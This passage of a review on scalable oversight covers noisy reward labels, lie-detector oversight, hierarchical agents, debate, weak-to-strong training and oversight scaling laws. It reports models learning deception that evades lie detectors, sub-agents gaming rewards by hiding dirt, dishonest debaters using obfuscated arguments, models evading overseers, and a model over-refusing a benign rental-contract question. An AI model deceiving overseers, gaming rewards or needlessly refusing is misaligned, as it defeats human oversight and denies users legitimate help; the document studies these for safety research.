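Pan and colleagues tested CleanRM on three public datasets. They kept 5% of the training labels clean and flipped some of the others, with probabilities that differed between responses. The table shows R², which is 1 for a reward model that predicts the clean test labels perfectly and 0 for one that always predicts their average.

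| Training | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy labels, no correction | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| SelectiveRM, which uses no clean labels | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| TrainRef, the best earlier method with clean labels | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM with a single error rate | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

CleanRM did well only with separate error rates. It beat SelectiveRM, Pan and colleagues' earlier method, by only 0.02 to 0.06, so the clean labels may not have added much. Several older methods also had a lower average absolute error than CleanRM.

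The improvement carried over to language models. On HarmBench, a test that uses harmful requests, a Qwen model scored 0.67 for safety when trained with the uncorrected reward model, 0.75 with TrainRef and 0.79 with CleanRM. On UltraFeedback, the benefit of adding clean labels levelled off once they made up about 3% of the training data.

These errors were artificial, and the main comparison doesn't include a reward model trained only on the clean 5%, so it's unclear how much the noisy labels contributed. CleanRM also assumes that the two error rates for each response add up to less than 100%. That assumption fails when dirt is hidden under the rug, because a user who only glances at the floor approves every time, and the quick label then contains no information about whether the dirt was removed.

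### Sending suspicious responses to trusted reviewers

Careful reviewers can also replace cheap ones wherever an error seems likely. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) introduced Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors (SOLiD), which does this for deceptive responses. A lie detector uses a language model's internal activity to estimate how likely a response is to be deceptive. Suspicious responses go to expensive, trusted reviewers, and the rest go to cheap reviewers, who may prefer a plausible lie to an honest answer. A reward model then trains on both groups' judgements. The detector isn't used in later training, so the language model is less likely to learn to evade it.

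In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI (2026) tested SOLiD on models of up to 405 billion parameters. They set the detector to catch 99% of the deceptive responses in the training data. The rate of undetected deception was 34% for a Llama model with one billion parameters and 14% for the largest model, probably partly because deception is easier to detect in the internal activity of larger models. Even 14% is far more than the 1% that the detector missed in the training data, perhaps because training changed how the models wrote.

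Giving every suspicious response a bad rating, without asking the trusted reviewers, worked about as well because the detector rarely flagged honest responses. The reviewers therefore added little in this test.

SOLiD became impractical when the detector's training data didn't match the data used to train the language model. When set to catch 90% of deceptive responses, a detector trained on matching data flagged 0.3% of a Llama model's honest responses and 1.9% of a Qwen model's. Detectors trained on other datasets flagged 3.7% to 14% for Llama and 43% to 67% for Qwen. Trusted reviewers would have to read at least 4,300 of every 10,000 honest responses from the Qwen model instead of 190, so the detector would save them much less work.

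Training with a lie detector that misses too many lies can also make a model less honest. In *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*, Cundy (2025) reports that accurate detectors produced overwhelmingly honest models, while training with poor ones made over 80% of responses deceptive. Trusted reviewers can estimate how many lies a detector misses by reading a random sample of the responses it passes.

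The lies in FAR.AI's experiments were easy to spot because the conversation always contained the information that exposed them. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor that only read the text would have done better than their detector. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) separately tested detectors on 31 models prompted to lie and found that the detectors worked better on more capable models. But detectors that relied on internal activity or word probabilities did much worse on models trained to hold hidden beliefs. Anthropic also points out that a lie detector evaluates only what a model asserts, so the model can hide a lot without making a false statement.

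### Dividing a fixed budget

The best way to divide a budget depends on whether the labels are for measuring an agent or for training it. For measurement, Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derived the best share of episodes to rate carefully:

share = √[(cost of a cheap rating / cost of a careful rating) × E / (V − E)],

where V is the variance of the careful scores and E is the average squared difference between careful and cheap scores.

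Suppose the user first subtracts the half-point bias from the quick scores, so that V is 1 and E is 0.16. If a quick score takes one minute and an inspection takes 180, the best share of nights to inspect is 3.3%. In 300 hours, the user can give about 2,600 nights a quick score and inspect 85 of them, for a standard error of 0.047, compared with 0.10 if all 300 hours went to inspections. If E is about as large as V or larger, the quick scores aren't worth collecting.

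The user can save more by inspecting the nights on which the quick score is least reliable. In one of the paper's tests, the researchers used this approach to measure how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1, with about 40% of the budget that careful ratings alone required. Both raters in that test were language models. The improvement was smaller when the researchers had to use 200 careful ratings to learn how reliable the cheap ones were. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to several cheap raters with different costs and accuracies.

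*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains that researchers who treat cheap scores as if they were careful ones overestimate their chance of detecting a real effect and choose samples that are too small.

For training, the best division also depends on the budget. Mallen and Belrose trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to answer yes-or-no questions. They assumed that a correct label cost $1 and a label from a much smaller model cost $0.10. The table shows the best average accuracy for each budget when the model trained on the cheap labels and then the correct ones.

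| Budget | Accuracy | Cheap labels as a share of all labels |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

On a small budget, many rough labels improved the model more than a few correct ones. Once the model had enough rough labels, adding more helped little, and correct labels were a better use of money. With a budget of $257, spending about half on each kind worked best.

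Larger models needed fewer labels. On another test, GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with ten correct labels. But language models already contain a lot of knowledge relevant to questions like these, so the dollar thresholds are unlikely to apply to agents that have to learn a new task.

The best split between cheap and careful labels isn't known in advance, so it makes sense to buy labels in stages. *Full or Weak annotations?* (2023) did this for models that outline objects in images. After each purchase, its method trained models on different mixtures of the two kinds of label and used the results to choose the next purchase. Performance was close to that of the best fixed split.

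These methods all aim for good results on average, so rare faults need their own set of careful judgements. The 85 inspections in the robot example have only a 57% chance of including a fault that occurs on 1% of nights.

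## Does dividing a task into levels reduce the oversight it needs?

Dividing a task into levels can reduce the oversight it needs if a program can judge the lower levels. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a top-level agent makes a few abstract decisions, such as which room to clean next, and sub-agents carry them out. Amodei and colleagues argued that the top-level agent may be able to learn from very sparse rewards because it doesn't have to learn the details of carrying out its decisions. The sub-agents get frequent synthetic rewards, which depend on whether they completed their assignments and not on what the user thinks of the result.

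Suppose a night's cleaning takes 1,000 steps and the user gives one rating in the morning. The top-level agent divides the cleaning into ten subgoals of 100 steps each.

| Agent | Decisions per night | Rewards per night | Who provides the rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, no levels | 1,000 | 1 | User |
| Top-level agent | 10 | 1 | User |
| Sub-agent | 1,000 | 10, or up to 1,000 if every step earns one | Top-level agent |

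The user's rating now covers ten decisions instead of 1,000. If each decision is between two options, the top-level agent chooses among 1,024 plans, while a single agent would choose among about 10³⁰¹ sequences of steps. The sub-agent gets at least ten rewards a night without any work by the user.

This saves oversight only if the synthetic rewards take little human time to provide. A robot can check for itself whether it has reached the kitchen, but if the subgoal is a clean kitchen, somebody has to judge the result. If the user does this for all ten subgoals, they make ten judgements a night instead of one. That takes less time than a three-hour inspection of the whole office only if the judgements average less than 18 minutes each.

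### How the levels learn

Dayan and Hinton proposed feudal reinforcement learning in 1993. In this method, managers set tasks for sub-managers, who set tasks for the workers below them. A manager rewards its sub-managers for carrying out its orders, even if the orders turn out to be bad. The lower levels can therefore learn to follow orders while the upper levels are still learning which orders to give.

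In the options framework, which Sutton, Precup and Singh introduced in 1999, an option is a policy for a stretch of behaviour, such as a robot leaving a room. Each option has rules for where it can start and when it ends. The top-level agent picks an option, which then controls the robot until the option ends.

Later systems use neural networks for both levels. In FeUdal Networks (2017), a manager network picks a direction in its internal representation of the world, and a worker network earns extra reward for moving that way. HIRO (2018) uses goals that are easier to interpret, such as a position two metres ahead. *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) explains how HIRO trains each level. The upper policy sets a new goal every ten steps. At each step, the lower policy's reward is minus the agent's distance from the goal,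 so it gets −2 at two metres and −0.5 at half a metre. The upper policy learns from the sum of the task's rewards over those ten steps.

Nachum and colleagues also tested a version of options in which the lower policies trained directly on the task's own reward at every step. This hierarchy wouldn't reduce the oversight needed if people had to supply that reward.

### Where the gains come from

Nachum and colleagues studied why hierarchical agents do well, using four tasks for a simulated four-legged robot. The robot had to walk through a U-shaped corridor, push an obstacle aside to reach a target, push a block to a target, or push a block to a target in a maze. Hierarchical agents did well on these tasks, while ordinary single-level agents made hardly any progress.

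Hierarchy might make training easier, since the upper policy has fewer decisions to learn and chooses positions instead of joint movements. It might also improve exploration, because a robot that walks to random places encounters more of its environment than one that moves its joints at random.

To separate these explanations, the researchers first varied how many steps each upper-level decision covered, independently for training and exploration. In training, a decision only needed to cover more than one step, and this mattered most on two of the tasks. Longer decisions during exploration tended to help on three of the four tasks.

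They then trained a single-level "shadow" agent alongside the hierarchical one. It learned from 70% its own experience and 30% the hierarchical agent's. It also used multi-step rewards, learning from the sum of several successive rewards instead of one at a time. The shadow agent did about as well as the hierarchical agent on three tasks and slightly worse on the corridor. Multi-step rewards weren't enough without the hierarchical agent's experience.

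Finally, Nachum and colleagues gave single-level agents better ways to explore. In one method, an agent that pursued the task's reward took turns with another that walked to random goals. In the other, five agents all pursued the task's reward, and a randomly chosen one took control every few steps. Each method matched the hierarchical agent on three of the four tasks. Nachum and colleagues concluded that hierarchy helped in these tasks mainly by improving exploration. According to their paper, a 2008 study of options had also identified exploration as a key benefit.

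These results weaken the 2016 argument, which relies on the top-level agent having fewer decisions to learn. In these experiments, a single-level agent could get most of that benefit from multi-step rewards. Better exploration can still reduce oversight, because an agent that needs fewer attempts needs fewer ratings. But an agent can explore better without a hierarchy.

However, the simulator supplied the task's rewards automatically, so the experiments didn't test learning from a few human ratings. Nachum and colleagues acknowledge that other designs and tasks might give different results. They also didn't test whether skills transfer to new tasks, which could matter a lot for oversight. If a robot can already walk to any position, the user may only need to rate its plans when it learns a new task.

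### Human feedback at different levels

In *MENTOR*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2024) used human preferences to train only the upper level. A person compares two subgoals proposed by the upper policy, and a reward model learns from these choices. The lower policy gets an automatic reward for coming close enough to its subgoal. Zhou and colleagues didn't use preferences to train the lower policy because errors in the reward model might prevent that policy from completing its subgoals.

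People may prefer subgoals close to the final goal, even if the lower policy can't reach them yet. MENTOR therefore limits how far away a subgoal can be, and raises the limit as the lower policy improves. On six simulated tasks, mostly with robot arms, it learned faster and more consistently than most of the alternatives. One of these was PEBBLE, a single-level method that also learns from preferences. PEBBLE rarely succeeded on these tasks.

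It's unclear how much human time this would save. A script supplied most of the preferences, and the paper suggests judging subgoals by their distance from the final goal. If a program can judge them that way, there is no need to ask people. MENTOR differed from PEBBLE in several other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of asking about subgoals.

People can also give feedback at every level. Leike and colleagues proposed a separate reward model for each level of the agent. If the agent writes novels, low-level feedback might cover spelling, fluency and tone, while high-level feedback covers plot and character development, which nobody can judge from one paragraph. Each reward model trains its own level, so the agent doesn't have to work out which sentences weakened the plot.

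Dividing a task into levels doesn't make the high-level judgements any quicker. Suppose it takes one minute to judge a paragraph, but ten hours to judge a plot because someone has to read the whole novel. If people divide 100 hours equally between the two levels, they can judge 3,000 paragraphs but only five plots.

### Summarising books in parts

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) found a way to make high-level judgements with less human effort. They trained GPT-3 models to summarise whole books, mostly novels. A program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of 10 to 13 of these summaries, and so on until a single summary covered the whole book.

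People first wrote example summaries for the model to imitate, then compared pairs of the model's summaries to train a reward model. They judged each summary only against its immediate input, which was either a passage from the book or a set of shorter summaries, so they could judge the summary of a whole book without reading the book. Each summary received its own reward, and no reward passed between levels.

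People took more than 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to summarise it, over 50 times as long as one of the smaller tasks took. Wu and colleagues estimate that people could have summarised at most 2,000 whole books in the time needed for 100,000 examples and comparisons of parts.

People didn't need to judge every part of the tree of summaries. A model trained only on the first group of passages in each book, and on the summary of that group, did about as well on whole books as one trained on all levels. This probably worked because every level involved the same kind of task. Mopping and planning are different kinds of task, so a cleaning robot can't learn to plan a night's work from feedback on its mopping.

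To test the models, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the models' summaries from 1 to 7. At 12 hours per book, the reading alone would have taken about 960 hours, so measuring the quality of the final summaries still took a lot of human time. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and over 15% scored 5. On average, its summaries were much worse than the human ones.

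Summaries of whole books got lower ratings than those at any intermediate step, because errors built up from level to level. If each round of summarising keeps 90% of the important facts, four rounds keep only 66%. Raters also agreed less when the input summaries were less coherent, so the feedback became less reliable at higher levels. Training on all levels didn't improve the results, and the last model trained that way was noticeably worse than the one before, for reasons Wu and colleagues couldn't explain.

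Dividing the task caused some of the errors. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance, but the model saw only the passage and wrote that he had asked for "her hand in marriage". The final summary can also miss a theme, such as growing resentment, if the novel shows it through dozens of small details that are each too minor for a chapter summary. In a mystery novel, it can miss a clue that becomes important only later.

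Wu and colleagues suggest that raters could look up the original text when a summary seems confusing. They didn't try this, partly because their models could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time. Many current models can take in a whole novel, but a person still needs 12 hours to read it. The experiment shows that each judgement took raters much less time. It doesn't show how much human time the method saves for summaries of equal quality, because there was no comparison model trained on judgements of whole books.

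### Language models that direct other models

Developers now also train language models to delegate. *SwarmBench* (2026) defines an agent swarm as a system in which one model, the orchestrator, plans a task, creates sub-agents as needed and combines their results. The sub-agents can use different tools and work in parallel.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) calls the Kimi models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator. Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K2.5 describes swarms with up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 steps. The technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), explains how Moonshot trained the orchestrator.

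Only the orchestrator learns. The sub-agents are fixed copies of earlier versions of the model. Moonshot chose this design because of credit assignment: a correct final answer doesn't show that every sub-agent did its job, and a wrong one doesn't show that they all failed. The orchestrator's reward is

λ₁ × (reward for creating sub-agents) + λ₂ × (rate of finished subtasks) + (reward for the final result).

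Without the first term, the orchestrator may learn to do everything itself. But rewarding it for creating sub-agents can teach it to create many without dividing the work sensibly, so the second term rewards it only when they finish their subtasks. An orchestrator could still earn both bonuses by handing out trivial subtasks. Moonshot gradually reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so by the end of training the reward depends only on the final result.

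Moonshot also limits the number of steps in a way that favours parallel work. When several sub-agents work at the same time, only the longest run counts towards the limit. If the orchestrator takes one step to start three sub-agents, which take 20, 25 and 30 steps, the total is 31 instead of 76.

On BrowseComp, which tests difficult web research, K2.5 scored 60.6% as a single agent and 78.4% as a swarm. However, a single agent that discarded old material when its memory filled up scored 74.9%, 3.5 points below the swarm. On WideSearch, which involves gathering many pieces of information, the swarm scored 79.0% and the single agent 72.7%. The swarm also reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast.

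Moonshot compared the swarm with a single agent on accuracy and speed, but not on the number of human ratings each needed, so these results don't show that the swarm needed less human feedback. The reward for the final result came from rules for tasks with checkable answers and from reward models for general tasks.

*E³-Orch* (2026) describes a similar design in which only the orchestrator learns. It receives higher rewards for good results, low costs and complete plans. A plan counts as complete if it is well formed and the sub-agents can carry it out, so a complete plan can still leave out something the user wanted.

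OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can also run several agents in parallel, but Zhang found no public information on whether either company uses reinforcement learning to train the agents to coordinate. None of the 84 works in Zhang's collection described a way to train an orchestrator to decide when to stop.

Developers can also train a sub-agent and keep the model above it fixed. The survey *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) describes a three-billion-parameter search agent that at first earned rewards for answering questions correctly itself. This encouraged it to look for shallow evidence that was easy to copy instead of informative documents. In the next stage, it earned a reward only if a separate, fixed model answered correctly using the documents it found. This ties the sub-agent's reward to its purpose, but someone has to know the right answers.

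### When subgoals miss the goal

Any synthetic reward can go wrong as the search agent's first reward did. Amodei and colleagues warn that sub-agents may take actions that don't serve the top-level agent's real goals, just as the top-level agent's actions may not serve the user's.

Suppose the subgoal for the kitchen is a floor with no visible dirt. A sub-agent that sweeps the dirt under the rug gets full reward. If the user finds the dirt and gives the night a low rating, only the top-level agent receives that rating. Even if that agent works out that the kitchen was the problem, it still needs a better subgoal to set, such as getting the dirt into the bin.

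If the sub-agent's reward depended on the user's rating instead, the sub-agent would lose reward for hiding dirt. But one rating would again cover all 1,000 of its steps, which is the problem the levels were supposed to solve. The search agent avoided this problem because a program could check the final answer after every attempt. The cleaning robot's user could inspect one randomly chosen subgoal each night. If the ten subgoals are equally large, each inspection would take about 18 minutes, and the user would find the dirt after ten nights on average.

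Inspecting subgoals separately can still miss problems with the whole task. If a sub-agent moves lost phones out of each room before declaring the room tidy, every room passes inspection, but the phones end up in a pile in the corridor. To notice this, somebody has to look at the whole office, or at least ask whether anyone is missing a phone.

Somebody also has to check how the task is divided. Leike and colleagues point out that when people divide up an evaluation, the parts have to cover everything that matters. They suggest one agent could propose a division and another could identify what it leaves out. People could also judge a division by its results in the real world.

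Checking how tasks are divided takes the least work when the division stays the same. Wu and colleagues used one program to split every book, so they could study its weaknesses once. An orchestrator like Kimi's divides each task differently, so a person may have to check each division. If reading a plan with ten subgoals takes five minutes, checking 1,000 plans takes about 83 hours, compared with 3,000 hours for 1,000 full inspections. But a person who reads only the plan may not notice that it leaves out a room.

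## How does the oversight needed grow with the complexity of a task?

The human time needed to train an agent is roughly the number of judgements multiplied by the time each one takes. An agent also needs more judgements when many of them are wrong. A task can become more complex in ways that affect only some of these quantities. A larger office takes longer to inspect, but the user's standards may be the same as for a small one. If the user starts to care whether the windows are locked, the robot has something new to learn even though the office hasn't changed.

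### The number of judgements

In theory, the number can depend on how complicated the user's wishes are, regardless of how complicated the world is. Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, proved this for an agent that first explores without any rewards and records what it finds. It then asks a person whether certain actions in certain situations are good or bad. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of questions it needs is at most

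H × D² / Δ²,

where H is the number of steps in an episode and D measures the complexity of the reward function. Δ is the margin by which the person's chance of answering correctly exceeds one half, so someone who answers each question correctly with a probability of 80% has a Δ of 0.3. If the answers depend on a weighted sum of d known features, such as visible dirt and open windows, D grows in proportion to d.

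The size of the environment doesn't appear in the formula. A robot needs more time to explore a large office than a small one, but exploring takes no human time. A standard algorithm needs a reward for every step it takes, and it requires more rewards as the environment becomes more complex. It also requires four times as many to halve the permitted shortfall from the best policy. Halving the shortfall doesn't change Kong and Yang's bound, because each action is simply good or bad, and the agent knows the rewards exactly once it has classified every action correctly.

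Like an agent with an ensemble of reward models, this agent asks about the situation on which plausible reward functions disagree most. But it compares all the functions that nearly agree with each other on the situations it has already picked. This comparison doesn't depend on the person's answers, so the person can answer all the questions in one batch. In a small simulation with a person who was right only slightly more than half the time, the agent came within 0.01 of the best policy after about 2,000 steps and 150 questions.

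Under the formula, going from ten separate aspects of a task to twenty raises the bound fourfold. This is an upper limit, and if a person can rate each aspect on its own, twenty aspects may need only about twice as many ratings as ten. But aspects often interact. For example, an open window may be fine during the day but a serious fault at night. If any two of the twenty aspects can interact, there are also 190 pairs to learn about, which brings the number of features to 210 and raises the bound about 110-fold.

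The bound also grows with the length of the task, H, but only proportionally, because the algorithm learns a separate reward function for each step. If a robot's user applies the same standards all night, the robot could probably reuse the user's answers across steps.

Two assumptions make the theorem more optimistic than practice. The person must be right more often than wrong on every question, so the theorem doesn't cover users who make systematic errors, such as never looking under the rug. The agent must also have a list of features that can express what the user wants. If password protection isn't on the list, no choice of questions will teach the agent to value it.

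### The cost of each judgement

An agent might do a day's work at a time, such as adding a feature to a large program. If each result takes two hours to judge, 20,000 judgements take 40,000 hours, or about twenty years of full-time work for one person. If judging time grows in proportion to the task, a month's work takes about 40 hours to judge, and 20,000 judgements take 800,000 hours. A developer with only 40,000 hours of judging time could get only 1,000 judgements.

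Judging time doesn't have to grow like this, because some work is much easier to check than to do. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes a few seconds. Similarly, if a mathematical proof is written in a formal language, a program can check every step, however long the proof took to find. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that this is one reason his organisation hopes to automate theoretical work on alignment. Somebody still has to check that the theorem captures what matters, which can be the harder part.

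Checking work stops being easier than doing it when the judge has to show that something is absent. A program can work on a thousand inputs and still have a fault that another input would reveal. To be confident that a program has no security holes, a reviewer may have to understand it as well as its author does, which can take longer than writing it did.

Delayed consequences also make a task harder to oversee. The best test of a research proposal is to carry it out, which may take a year. A judge who can't wait has to predict the result, which requires much of the knowledge needed to write a good proposal. Leike and colleagues' assumption that evaluation is easier than production is therefore reasonable for a proof or a backflip, but much weaker for a plan.

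### Help from other AI systems

An AI assistant can save the judge time by pointing to the part of the work that matters. In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018), one model defends a claim and another attacks it. Suppose the claim rests on ten smaller claims, each of those on ten more, and so on for six levels, which gives a million claims at the bottom, too many for anyone to check. At each level, the attacker can pick one claim to dispute. After six choices, the judge has only one small claim to check, and making the argument ten times as large adds just one more choice.

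Debate can expose a flawed argument only if the opposing debater can find the flaw. Irving told 80,000 Hours that Beth Barnes ran experiments at OpenAI in which people debated physics problems before a judge who didn't know the answers. She and her colleagues found and fixed several ways for a dishonest debater to win, but got stuck on one. The dishonest debater gave a long, complicated argument that was wrong somewhere, and neither debater knew where. The honest debater could only object that there must be a mistake, and the dishonest debater could reply that an opponent who knew of a mistake would point to it.

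Researchers call these obfuscated arguments. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong, an attacker who has to guess has a 0.1% chance of picking it. A judge could reject every argument that is too complicated to search, but this would also reject correct ones. Irving considers the problem unsolved and thinks it can affect any method in which models help to supervise models, because a model may be better at finding evidence for a claim than against it.

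Experiments on debate have had mixed results. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had judges answer questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Debate raised accuracy from 48% to 76% for model judges and from 60% to 88% for human ones. However, the debaters could supply the information these judges lacked by quoting the story. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also found that debate helped on tasks of this kind, but when the judges had all the information and were simply weaker than the debaters, debate did not consistently improve on judging alone.

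Checking research is closer to the second case. In *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*, Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026) found that debate had little or no benefit compared with a single judge.

Irving also doubts that we can learn much from current experiments about debates between far stronger systems. People can argue for hours and exchange dozens of points, but he reports that models' accuracy drops sharply after a few turns.

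### The accuracy of the judgements

Oversight also takes more human time when raters are less accurate, and this increase multiplies the others. In Kong and Yang's formula, a fall in the raters' accuracy from 80% to 70% reduces Δ from 0.3 to 0.2 and multiplies the number of questions by 2.25. If the task also has twice as many aspects and takes twice as long to judge, the human time grows in the worst case by a factor of 4 × 2 × 2.25 = 18, from 40,000 hours to 720,000.

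Research proposals can be hard to judge. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models can tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals in response to research questions. Four researchers scored each question's proposals from one to five, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

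The researchers often disagreed. Their estimated agreement was 53% before discussion and 68% for judgements they made with strong confidence afterwards. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, but others arose because someone had misread the proposal, which discussion can correct. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points and limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, with an estimated agreement of 77%.

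The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal in 60% of the pairs. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten points, so the result is barely distinguishable from guessing. Most of the other models scored close to 50%, including some among the best at general agentic tasks. In November 2026, Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two scored near chance and one below it, so the newer models showed no clear improvement.

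The 77% figure is also an estimate. Baig and colleagues drew each proposal's score at random from the two researchers in the other discussion pair, so different people might have scored the two proposals. Agreement was 83% when the same other researcher had scored both, but this was true for only 50 of the 92 pairs. Agreement also doesn't show that the researchers were right, because nobody carried out the proposals and the researchers could share the same mistaken preferences.

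The model did better on 74 pairs of proposals that answered different questions, with 69% correct. If those pairs are among the 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how closely each one answers it.

AI systems do much better at research when they can measure the result. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents try to reduce ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. Each failure had a score, so an agent could try a method, see whether the score improved and try again. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

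The two results are compatible. Choosing a good direction requires prediction, while the agents in the second study could run many trials instead. But their success depended on people having already devised a way to score each failure. When nobody knows how to measure a problem, people still have to judge the quality of the work, and *TASTE* suggests that models can't yet do this for them.

### From weak supervisors to strong learners

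The need for accurate judgements would grow more slowly if an agent could learn more than its supervisors know. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using a small model in place of the human supervisor. The small model labelled examples, making some mistakes, and a larger model trained on those labels. The researchers compared the larger model with one of the same size trained on correct labels.

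They measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (score with correct labels − supervisor's score).

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 78%, and a model of the student's size trained on correct labels scores 90%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 18/30, or 60%. A student that copies all its supervisor's mistakes has a PGR of zero.

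Students usually outperformed their supervisors. The idea is that a large model already has some grasp of, say, whether a review is positive, so the labels only need to show it which question to answer. On language tasks, rewarding the student for keeping its own confident answers when they conflicted with the labels improved the results. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the typical performance gap recovered (PGR) from about 25% to nearly 80%.

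The results were much worse on the task closest to RLHF, where students learned to predict which chatbot response people preferred. The PGR there was often about 10% and rarely more than 20%. On chess puzzles, it was near zero when the supervisor was very weak. The setup may also have been easier than real supervision, because small models make different mistakes from people, and a large model may learn and copy human mistakes more readily.

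Another possibility is to supervise an agent only on tasks that people can judge well, and hope that what it learns carries over to harder ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) by training models on easy questions, such as school science, and evaluating them on hard ones, such as university science. The models usually improved 70% to 100% as much as they would have if trained on hard questions. Hard questions are also more expensive to label and more likely to be labelled wrongly, so in some cases it was better to collect easy ones.

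Judging may carry over from easy problems to hard ones better than problem-solving. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), Sun, Yu and colleagues trained graders on the easier levels of competition maths problems and used them to pick or reward solutions to the harder ones. A 34-billion-parameter model with human supervision on only the easy problems reached 52.5% on a test that included all levels, when a grader chose among 1,024 attempts at each problem. But the hard problems in both studies were harder versions of the easy ones. Many easy judgements about a robot's mopping may not help when it must plan a week's work.

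Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that weak-to-strong training worked better when the supervisor and the student knew different things. They also found that different models' mistakes became more alike as the models improved. This trend would reduce that benefit and make models less useful for checking one another.

In 2026, Anthropic used weak-to-strong training to test automated research. *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that human researchers had recovered 23% of the performance gap between two small models, and that a team of Claude agents then found methods that recovered 97%. The best method recovered 94% of the gap on new maths problems but only 47% on coding. When Anthropic tried the approach in training a much larger model, it found no statistically significant improvement. The agents could check the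 share of the gap recovered after every attempt because the experimenters had the correct labels. Tasks that nobody can judge have no such labels, so nobody can calculate this share or tell a good method from a bad one.

Training can fail to carry over to new tasks. Around 2022, Irving and his colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without being racist. When they later trained it to write poetry, it still answered factual questions properly but was willing to write extremely racist poems. The interviewer suggested that stronger models may generalise better. Irving accepted that they might, but said that developers were relying on this too much. He added that a recent Claude model had mistaken his question about a rental contract for a cyberattack.

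Some evidence supports the more hopeful view. For example, Hollinsworth and colleagues found a lower rate of undetected deception in larger models. But this evidence comes from tasks where people know the right answer, and we can infer little from it about tasks where they don't.

### How far apart can overseer and agent be?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how the chance of successful oversight depends on the gap in ability. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and a model that tries to get past it, and measured skill with Elo scores, the system used in chess. If the overseer has a score of G and the other model a score of H, the overseer wins with probability

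1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Players with equal scores each win 50% of the time. A player who is 200 points ahead wins 76% of the time, and one who is 400 points ahead wins 91%.

In each game, every model got one score as overseer and another as the model being overseen. Engels and colleagues compared both scores with the model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' responses. They expected each game score to stay flat while models are too weak to play the game at all, then rise in a straight line as general ability increases. The score would become flat again once a model plays as well as the game allows, as when two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw. Models playing a simple counting game roughly followed this pattern. In the more realistic games, parts of the curve could be missing because no model was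 weak or strong enough to show them.

How much overseers and the models they oversee each gain from general ability matters more than the scores of any one pair. If overseers gain more, oversight becomes easier as both improve. If they gain less, an overseer that is adequate today will eventually fail.

Oversight can also work in stages, which Engels and colleagues call nested scalable oversight. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and so on. Every stage has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each stage.

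Suppose one point of general ability adds one point to both scores in the game, and an overseer facing a model of equal ability has a 400-point advantage. If the final model is 400 points stronger in general ability than the first overseer, the gap cancels the advantage in a single stage, and the overseer wins 50% of the time. With two stages of 200 points each, the overseer keeps a 200-point advantage and wins each stage 76% of the time, so it wins both 58% of the time (0.76 × 0.76). Three stages lower this to 56%, because the extra chance to fail outweighs the smaller gap. If the final model is 800 points stronger, the best plan has four stages and succeeds only a third of the time.

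Engels and colleagues used the slopes from their experiments to estimate the best chance of success at a gap of 400 points.

| Game | Estimated success | Who gains more from general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying a hidden opponent in a group | 13.5% | Overseer |
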